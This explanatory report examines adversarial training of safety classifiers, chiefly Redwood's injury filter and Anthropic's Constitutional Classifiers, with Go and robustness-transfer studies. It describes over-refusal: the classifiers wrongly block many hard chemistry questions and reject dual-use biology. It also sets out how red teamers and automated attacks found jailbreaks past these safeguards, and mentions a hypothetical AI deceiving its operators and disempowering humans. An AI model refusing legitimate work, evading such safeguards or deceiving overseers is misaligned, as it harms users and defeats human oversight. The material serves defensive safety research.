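Without a filter, about 2.4% of snippets contained an injury. The baseline, which used ordinary training and a strict threshold, reduced this to about 0.003%, an 800-fold improvement. This left little further improvement from adversarial training that the test could measure.

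The remaining numbers are too small to rank the classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 are plausible if the expected number is anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, which gives a 95% interval for the false negative rate of 0.01% to 0.30%. Three misses give almost the same interval, 0.03% to 0.36%. The final classifier caught one injury that the baseline had missed, but missed another that the baseline had caught.

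A larger test could have separated them, at a price. Suppose that the baseline really misses 0.08% of injuries and the final classifier half as many. In independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 57,000 injurious snippets per classifier, or 2.3 million random ones. Redwood's labelling cost about $10,000 for 30,000 snippets, so 2.3 million would have cost nearly $800,000. (Testing both classifiers on the same snippets would reduce the number somewhat.)

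The team also tried less strict thresholds, where every classifier misses more injuries and differences should be easier to see. The classifiers with more adversarial training did not do noticeably better or worse at these thresholds either.

Estimating the failure rate of the whole system took an extra step, because some prompts give the filter more chances to make a mistake. After a peaceful opening, the classifier might accept the first sentence it sees. In the middle of a sword fight it might reject 20 sentences before accepting one, and each is an opportunity to let an injury through. The team therefore gave each accepted snippet i a weight based on aᵢ, the share of possible continuations of its prompt that the classifier accepts:

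$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}\qquad\text{where } w_i=\frac{1}{a_i}$$

Here cᵢ is 1 if the snippet contains an injury and 0 if not. Suppose that half of all prompts are peaceful and half are violent. The classifier accepts 90% of continuations after peaceful prompts and 10% after violent ones. Injuries appear in 1% of the accepted continuations of violent prompts and in none of the others. A simple count over accepted snippets gives a failure rate of 0.1%, because only 10% of them come from violent prompts. In use, every prompt gets an answer, so the true rate is 0.5%, and the weights correct for the difference.

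They also make the estimate less stable, since one missed injury after a violent prompt can count as much as 100 after peaceful ones. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their sample probably left out a few such cases, so the true failure rate could be much higher than the one in the table.

At these rates, unreliable labels also become a problem. Labellers disagreed about 391 of the random snippets, over 100 times as many as any classifier missed. The four classifiers' nine misses involve only four different snippets. The researchers considered only one of those clearly injurious, a remark implying that another character had died. In another, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good last time", which could mean that he was hurt or that he was drunk. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers of the test set could not answer "unsure", so they had to label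 borderline cases like this one as either injurious or harmless.

### The attack test

For the second test, contractors attacked all four classifiers with the rewriting tool. The team assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day, recorded the hours worked and had other people check whether the results really contained injuries. Finding one adversarial example took an average of 13 minutes against the baseline and 26 minutes against the final classifier. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. (The abstract in the conference proceedings reports a "tripling" without the tool, but the latest version of the paper replaces it with these figures, an increase of 2.2 times.)

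Deliberate search worked very well, which supports premise 3. The baseline failed on about one in 33,000 outputs, so finding one failure by random sampling would have cost Redwood around $10,000 in labels. A contractor using the tool could find one in 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8, and the announcement described this tool-assisted attack as about 1,000 times cheaper. Most of the saving came from searching deliberately, because finding a failure without the tool took 20 minutes, which would have cost about $12.

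The contractors could write any sentence they liked, including ones the generator would almost never produce, so they found failures of the classifier and not necessarily of the whole system. Ziegler defends this choice by arguing that a generator with hidden aims could decide for itself what to write. In that case, the test measures how hard it would be for the generator to get an injury past the classifier.

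The value of the tool is uncertain. In an informal trial during the project, one contractor found an example every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. In the larger comparison, the difference was a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

Training also fixed some of the faults the search had found, as premise 4 requires. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Examples written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so training had created few new faults.

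Doubling the time a contractor needs to find an adversarial example is a small gain for a high-stakes setting. The time would have to double about 12 more times to reach a full working year of 2,000 hours, and nothing in the experiment suggests that later doublings would be as easy as the first.

### The team's second thoughts

The May announcement had described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing another goal. By August, Ziegler was calling the results "a little bit disappointing". In September he published a fuller reassessment under his username, dmz. dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that the announcement had given a misleading impression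 of how much the team had accomplished. The team added a notice to the original post.

Disappointingly, adversarial training produced no detectable reduction in the random failure rate. With two or three misses per classifier, the true rate might have halved or doubled without the test detecting it. Ziegler said that in hindsight the result was not very surprising, and the announcement had already noted that adversarial examples look quite different from random snippets. The result is still bad news for premise 5, because the team had hoped that training on some failures would make others disappear, and it has no evidence that this happened on ordinary inputs.

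Severe failures also remained. After the paper was published, co-author Nate Thomas spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a garden scene in which a character suddenly and unmistakably dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, about half the threshold. Contractors had needed 26 minutes on average to find mostly borderline examples, and a skilled attacker took about 14 minutes longer to produce an obvious death. This is a single example, but the paper reports a similar one that took a researcher about an hour.

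The classifier had also barely learned from its own adversarial data. In the training set, 79% of the tool-assisted rewrites were labeled "injurious". But on rewrites held out from training, the classifier estimated the probability of injury at below 50% in more than 99% of cases. dmz explains that the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

The classifier could still block such rewrites because the threshold was so low. Training only had to raise a rewrite's score above 0.2% for the filter to block it, so the classifier did not have to identify the injury. The paper reports very low miss rates on held-back examples from every type of attack that a classifier had trained on.

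Attacks that rewrote a passage word by word left odd phrasing, and the classifier may have learned to flag that phrasing without getting any better at recognising injuries. dmz suspects this explains much of the apparent gain in robustness. It would account for the longer attack times, the resistance to older attacks and the lack of any visible change on random snippets.

Some evidence suggests that style is not the whole explanation. The classifiers trained only on manual examples and paraphrases had no tool-assisted rewrites in their training data, yet attacking them with the tool took longer than attacking the baseline. The time needed without the tool also more than doubled. But contractors could have used similar tricks in every round, and dmz says many of them found simple tactics and applied them repeatedly. If all the attacks shared a style, that could explain these results too. The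 experiment cannot settle the question because the classifiers were never tested on an unrelated kind of attack.

### Proposed remedies

The retrospective proposes training on the most severe failures. Contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, and the easiest way was to make the injury ambiguous. In one typical example, a character says with a shrug that somebody else had made it look easy the day before, and the reader has to infer from an earlier sentence that she means slitting a throat. Training on hints like this may give a classifier few plainly described deaths to learn from. Paying contractors for severity would have changed what they looked for.

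The broad definition of injury made this worse. The project used it for both training and testing, so every borderline mistake counted as a catastrophe. Ziegler told Filan that he would now use a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a broader one for training. The classifier would then also learn to block ambiguous cases, but a mistake on one would not count as a catastrophe.

Another proposal is to retrain much more often. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. The update raised the average time per example from 13 to 22 minutes, but in the long periods before and after it, contractors could keep using any tactic that worked. With frequent small updates, the classifier would learn to block each tactic soon after it appeared, and contractors would have to find another. If oddly worded passages stopped working, they would eventually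 have to write passages that looked like ordinary fiction. The classifier would then have to recognise the injury itself rather than the style of the attack.

dmz expects the same difficulty with far more capable systems. If the attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to defend against those particular attacks without becoming robust in general.

### Failures of capability and competent catastrophes

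The most far-reaching proposal is to change the task. A capability failure happens because a system does not understand its situation well enough. The injury classifier fails this way whenever it does not recognise that a sentence implies an injury, and even a model trying its best would make such mistakes. A competent catastrophe, by contrast, is one that a system can cause only because it is capable. dmz's example, which could not happen by accident, is an AI that hacks into the data centre it runs in, feeds the operators false data so that everything looks normal, and then disempowers humans.

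The distinction between capability failures and competent catastrophes resembles Christiano's division between benign and malign failures, but it is based on the skill a failure requires rather than the goal behind it. Ziegler expects capability failures to become less common as AI systems improve. Competent catastrophes could become more dangerous, because a more capable system can do more harm if it pursues the wrong goal.

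A failure of capability reveals little about how hard alignment is. A much larger classifier would probably have missed fewer injuries, but the team would have learned only that larger models read better. Quintin Pope, commenting under dmz's post, gave the garden scene to GPT-3, which failed to notice the violence when he asked directly but found it when he had the model go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, since he had built the example to fool Redwood's classifier, and that the real test was how easily the tools could find failures in any given model. But Pope's point was that the same model gave both answers, so some of the missing ability depended on how people used it.

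The team originally planned not to count a missed injury as a failure if the generator did not understand the injury either. One way to check was to let a language model continue the story and see whether it wrote as though someone had been hurt. In one ambiguous battle scene, smaller models continued as though nothing had happened, while the largest GPT-3 model understood the injury. The published tests relied on human labels alone, so they mix injuries the models could not have understood with ones they should have caught.

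Other lessons from the project hold regardless of why the classifier failed. Contractors reused tactics that worked and drifted towards ambiguous cases because their instructions rewarded both. The classifier may have learned the style of the attacks because style was enough to predict the label. Developers training a more capable system could face the same problems, which come from the incentives in the training loop.

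To study something closer to competent catastrophes, dmz suggests counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself instead of adding a filter. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because it could write a vivid description of an injury only by chance. Any model that failed regularly would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid describing them.

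One of the team's main reasons for optimism is that leaving a data centre alone takes no skill, unlike hacking it. A capable system with the right incentives should therefore find it easy to avoid that kind of catastrophe.

The argument shows that such a system could avoid the catastrophe, not that it always would. Developers still have to find the situations in which the system would otherwise cause it, or hope that good behaviour in training carries over to them. A capable system might also learn to recognise tests, but nothing in an injury classifier's task would lead it to do so. Removing failures of capability makes an experiment more relevant to alignment but leaves premises 3 and 5 as uncertain as before.

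Failures of capability can also be catastrophic, as in the Cruise crash. If a developer relies on a classifier to keep dangerous information from users, the classifier's only task is to recognise that information, and a failure does the same harm whatever its cause.

### Neither a success nor a clean negative result

The project did not meet Redwood's original goal of having no failures that the team could find, because the team found failures both by random sampling and by deliberate search. dmz does not consider the project a clean negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain the outcome. The models were small, most of the adversarial examples were borderline, and the team retrained too rarely. The project is evidence that a team that makes many mistakes will not easily achieve robustness on a difficult task. In dmz's view, it provides little evidence about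 what a better-run project could achieve on a more tractable task.

That reading is fair, but it depends on explanations that the team never tested. To get a clean negative result, the team would have had to correct these mistakes, try again and still fail. When a commenter asked why the team was not making a second attempt, Ziegler replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks.

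How disappointing the result is also depends on what it is compared with. Image researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, with limited success. A closer comparison is with language models trained on examples that people wrote to fool them, such as those from Dynabench, a project at Meta. Nate Thomas agrees that this is the right comparison, but the only Dynabench model he tried, which judged whether a text was positive or negative, seemed to him substantially less robust than Redwood's classifier, though this was only an impression.

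The team moved on to tasks where a simple program can recognise a failure, so they could run many more rounds of attack and training without waiting for contractors. They wanted to know whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and whether a few large, varied batches of examples could replace frequent retraining.

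## Classifiers that block weapons-related answers

Redwood used a classifier to guard against fictional injuries. Anthropic places classifiers in much the same position, between a language model and its users, to stop the model from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These Constitutional Classifiers are the largest test of premises 4 and 5 in a deployed product. People have spent thousands of hours attacking them for prize money, and Anthropic has rebuilt them in response.

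### Training data from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe training that starts with a constitution, a list of plain-English rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, producing or spreading listed chemicals. They allow school chemistry and questions about common medicines. They also allow requests for help with unrelated crimes, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is not meant to catch those.

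Language models then write the training examples.

1. A helpful-only model, which has had no training in refusing, writes requests in every category of the constitution and then writes answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. In the augmentation step, programs rewrite the examples in other languages, in other words and in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. In automated red teaming, a model works from descriptions of known jailbreaks to invent new ones and tries them on a target system. The successful ones can go into the training data.

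Each example gets its label from the category it was written for, so nobody has to read it, which avoids the labelling work that limited Redwood. But only step 4 is adversarial training in the strict sense, because step 3 produces examples that look like attacks whether or not they would fool a classifier.

Step 4 needed careful filtering because many of the "successful" attacks got an answer to a different question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped with what a helpful-only model says when asked directly. They also added about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons, so the classifiers would not learn to block every question on those subjects.

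### Scoring an unfinished answer

The original design has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, generation stops.

Training the output classifier is awkward because each label describes a whole answer, and a harmful answer can begin innocently. Let sₜ be the classifier's score after t tokens. Sharma and colleagues compare the label with a blend of the current score and the highest score so far:

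$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{u\le t}s_u$$

The setting ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At ω = 1, each token's score becomes the highest score so far, so 0.02, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.30 become 0.02, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90. This matches how the classifier works in use, where an answer cannot resume once it has stopped. Training on the maximum from the beginning can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token then has any effect.

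The classifier can still stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues cut the answers to 10,000 attacks at the point where the output classifier would have stopped each one, and found that 117 already contained harmful information.

### Why the target is universal jailbreaks

Anthropic aims to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful queries in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert building a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

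They illustrate this with a simple model in which a project has N steps and every step must succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and with partial help 50%. Going by their most successful red teamer, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then

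$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

The chance of success falls from 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, to 0.77¹⁰, or 7%, for a ten-step project, but only from 95% to 77% for a one-step project. The target therefore suits long projects, but gives little protection if the danger lies in a single answer. The model also treats the steps as independent, although a person whose experiment fails can ask another question, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

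Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the choice of target. He would have counted a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions as evidence of a worrying gap. His criticism is fair if the standard is no catastrophic failures, but Anthropic has settled for making repeated failure difficult.

### Two systems in 2025

The 2025 results come from two different systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's figures.

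| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Subject | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Test | 183 active red teamers, over 3,000 hours | Held-out automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% refused, against 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals in ordinary use | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
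| Extra compute | High, no figure given | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

A language model graded each answer by how much of the detail in an unguarded model's answer it included. None of the 113 reports reached half of that detail on all ten questions, and nine reached it on more than six. No report gave full detail on more than five questions, though the best red teamer did so on six across all of their reports. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, so Sharma and colleagues think their answers were less useful than the scores suggest.

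This result is less impressive given that the filter blocked 44% of ordinary traffic. Blocking that much leaves a large margin for error, but no company could sell such a product. The later version solved the excessive blocking, but in the paper it was tested only against automated attacks.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers affect specialists much more than this average suggests. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

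Between 3 and 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to block answers about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total on over 300,000 chats. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal jailbreak.

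The participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The results are only weak evidence that the prototype was stronger. Its testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, while participants in the public challenge found one in 3,700 hours. But if both systems had been equally hard to break, a single universal jailbreak would still have had a 44% chance of turning up in the public challenge.

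### What the adversarial examples contributed

None of these results shows what the system would have done without adversarial examples. Sharma and colleagues did vary the amount of augmentation in an experiment that used a quarter of the usual training data. Classifiers trained with more kinds of rewriting generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. This supports premise 4, and perhaps premise 5, but the examples resembled attacks and were not failures found by a search.

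Sharma and colleagues say that automated red teaming improved the prototype, but they don't say by how much. They didn't train the later version, which produced the 95% figure, on attacks from the automated search. They left this data out because the harmless questions that came with it were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the classifier. Even when they used such data, it generally made up less than 2% of the training examples, compared with 11% adversarial data for the injury classifier.

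Including examples generated from the list of permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier that cannot tell ordinary chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid annoying users, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

The best evidence for premise 5 is that the guarded system refused over 95% of 5,681 held-out attacks, which were built from techniques and rewritings that the augmentation had not used. But the test was not wholly separate from the tuning, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset. The attacks were also new only to the input classifier. The output classifier saw the model's answers, which may have looked familiar, and some of the attacks damaged those answers in ways that probably made them easier to spot.

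The team first tried training the language model itself on successful attacks. They built separate classifiers partly because, in preliminary experiments, the protection from this training did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

### A new design

Further testing found two classes of attack that the two-classifier system handled badly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attribute much of the weakness to the system judging requests and answers separately, since an answer can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the request. The attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The size of the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce capability less.

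Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. They used their standard input classifier for this without special training, so any gain came mainly from giving it both texts. Deliberate search had exposed the fault, as premise 3 predicts, but fixing it required a design change, because more training examples could not have taught the old output classifier to interpret an answer whose meaning depended on a request it never received.

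Because the exchange classifier increased the cost of the safeguards by 50%, the team built a two-stage system. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because a flag only sends traffic to the larger classifier for another check.

In the production system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model already computes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Their mistakes are less similar than those of two external classifiers, which helps with the problem of shared blind spots that Littlewood and Strigini found in software.

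The probe also has to learn from labels that describe whole exchanges. Two answers can begin identically and only one of them turn harmful, in which case ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in training of

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

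where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ is set to 1. A position that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so an innocent opening has almost no influence.

Red teamers attacked each of the four systems. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get a system to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Compute is how much computation the safeguards use relative to the old design.

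| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Answered all eight | Traffic refused | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

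The savings are large and well supported. Anthropic says the production system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals is more modest than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. The old design that the red teamers attacked for this comparison refused 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the production one.

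Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic says nobody has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues themselves define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of the target queries, so an attack that gets answers to six of the eight meets their definition.

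### Thirteen against two

Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier's rate of vulnerabilities was less than half the old design's. They conclude that it is substantially more robust, but the vulnerability counts are too small to establish this.

Suppose that the two systems were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. On average it would have had 3.7 of them. The probability of two or fewer is

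$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx0.25$$

A change that had no effect would thus produce a result at least this good a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier could be anywhere from 20 times as robust as the old design to half as robust. If the true rates are the observed ones, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take roughly 2.2 million queries against each system.

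The production system's result is even weaker evidence. It had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which gives a 95% upper limit of 24 per million, higher than the rate observed for the old design.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If nothing had improved, a total that low would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence of progress, though the calculation treats three different systems as one, and the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

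All these calculations also assume that the queries are independent trials, which they are not. A red teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, and once an idea works, related ones may work too. Suppose five people found the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design and one person found both vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. If we count successful people instead of vulnerabilities, the chance of a result at least this favourable rises from 25% to 54%.

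Many red-team queries could not have succeeded even without the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of the queries sent to the prototype and replayed them on a helpful-only model, and only about 16% produced an answer judged harmful. People had often made their questions harmless while trying to get past the classifiers.

The campaigns differed in other ways. The old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters much, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and stopped counting queries against a limited credit. People who can send queries freely may send more for each idea, which would lower the vulnerability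 rate even if the system were no harder to break. The totals also include only users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, so the classifiers' strictness affects which queries count.

Hours of skilled effort might be a better measure. The four attacks that fully broke the old design took 27 hours on average, and the one that fully broke the exchange classifier took 100. But these times are self-reported, and the second figure comes from only one attack.

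### Attackers outside the bounty

The two-stage system has no entry in the column for attacks that answered all eight questions. The bounty offered up to $35,000, but participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. As one would expect from Rohin Shah's objection, one group's failure to break a system is little evidence that a more capable group would also fail.

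The UK's AI Security Institute has since done something similar. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fully automated attack produced universal jailbreaks of the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. The production system began its trial on live traffic four days later, so the result may not apply to it.

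The low price is somewhat misleading. The attack took months to develop, and the researchers used accounts that Anthropic had agreed not to ban. An ordinary account that set off so many flags would probably have lost access early. Davies and colleagues conclude that a developer has to watch for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judge each exchange separately. Such monitoring limits how long an attacker can keep trying, much as Railway's 48-hour delay limited the damage from a bad command, but it doesn't make the classifier more reliable.

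Their attack also shows that a system can have a low vulnerability rate and still be completely broken. A campaign consisting only of this attack would have recorded one vulnerability in 660,000 queries, or 1.5 per million, a lower rate than any system in the table achieved.

Such an attack is beyond most people, and the classifiers are meant to stop people with limited skill. The results against that group are fairly encouraging. Participants in a paid contest typically needed tens of hours to find an attack that worked on most of the questions, whereas Redwood's contractors needed 26 minutes to get one description of an injury past the final classifier. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a defence that takes an amateur a week to defeat is useful even if an expert can defeat it.

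### Real traffic, and traffic without a filter

Reports from real use are harder to interpret. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In one, the biological classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. In another, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers restricted the researcher to weaker models.

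Cases like these show that the classifiers catch some worrying requests, but not what share of them, because Anthropic can only describe the misuse it detected. The research involved in such requests can also lead to vaccines. According to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, newer models such as Claude Fable 5 altogether reject biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, so a virologist may face a false positive rate far above 0.05%.

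The largest known gap arose because the classifiers were switched off, not because they were inaccurate. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, in many cases poorly.

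A smaller fault of this kind had appeared during the prototype's bug bounty. Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Adversarial training cannot fix such faults, because the classifier has either classified the text correctly or never received it. Red teamers can find them by attacking the complete system, as they did in the bounty, but not if the fault is in a channel that nobody asks them to test.

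Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate red teaming, and the remaining 62 came from other sources. These counts depend on a single model's judgement, and the share of harmful transcripts it missed is unknown.

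## Whether protection extends to attacks not trained on

Premise 5 is easier to test on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether a Go program won its game or whether a spam filter's answer matched the known label.

Protection can carry over from the training examples to three things.

1. New examples of the same attack. Redwood's classifiers, for instance, missed very few held-back examples of the attack types they had trained on.
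2. A different attack. Anthropic's later system refused over 95% of held-out attacks, which used techniques missing from its training data.
3. An adversary that adapts to the defence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, describe a version of the Go program KataGo that had learned to beat two attacks. A new adversary trained against that version won 75% of its games.

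How much protection a developer needs depends on where the failures come from. Rare accidents in ordinary use don't change in response to a defence, so protection against a wide range of fixed inputs may be enough. Someone seeking weapons advice will change tactics, so the defence has to keep working as they adapt.

### Different attacks on the same system

Early research on image classifiers suggested that training against one attack may not protect against another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against five kinds of alteration at various strengths, 32 attacks in all, and tested each classifier on every attack. Three kinds changed the pixels directly, one changed the picture's compressed form, and one warped the picture as if it were printed on stretched rubber.

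Training against strong warping made the classifiers better at handling it but worse at handling all the other attacks. Most researchers trained against attacks that limited how far any single pixel could change. Training against attacks that limited the total change instead gave slightly less protection against that usual attack and more against the other four kinds.

Kang and colleagues also warn that a careless choice of attack strengths can produce almost any conclusion. For example, a defence will seem to generalise well if the unfamiliar attacks in the test are weak.

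In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on language models. They used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attacks added a short string of text that left the correct answer unchanged. An attack succeeded if the model then gave a wrong answer on an example it had previously got right.

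Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

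Adversarial training helped models of every size that Howe and colleagues tested. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection but more computation, because each example takes more computation to process.

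The next table shows how far the protection carried over to other attacks. The first four rows are for models trained against a search-based attack that added its string to the end of the text.

| Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| The same attack with a longer search | Protection held at every size |
| A weaker attack of another design | Protection held at every size |
| The same attack with the string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones less |
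| The same attack with the string at the beginning | No reliable protection at any size |
| Search-based attack, after training on random strings | Small models improved from over 95% success to under 75%, large ones gained less |

The fourth row is the most worrying, because moving the irrelevant string from the end of the email to the beginning removed most of the benefit of training. A person would find the string no more confusing at the beginning, so the models had evidently not learned a general rule to ignore irrelevant text. This test was expensive, so there was only one training run for each model size.

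### The Go experiments

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues published an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, even though Go should be a favourable setting for robustness. KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponents can choose only from the legal moves, and it is trained entirely to be hard to beat. The adversary was a poor player that amateurs could defeat. It won through the cyclic attack, in which KataGo fails to detect that a large ring of its own stones is in danger. Human players can easily learn to avoid this mistake.

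Tseng and colleagues examined three defences.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions based on that attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it won again or the round's budget ran out. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

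The third defence changed the network's architecture instead of using adversarial training. Several other strong Go programs had the same weakness, and all of them probably used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to see whether the weakness would disappear.

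The table shows how each defence performed. Training compute is in GPU-days (one graphics chip running for one day) and includes the compute used for the earlier programs each defence was built from.

| Defence | Games won by the original attack | Games won by a new adversary | Cost of the new adversary | Cost of the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions | 0% | 56% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
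| Nine rounds of training | Low single digits | 42% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 2,632 | 563 |

The new adversaries achieved their results against a defended program that examined 65,536 positions before each move. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64, so these adversaries were beating it when it was playing close to its best.

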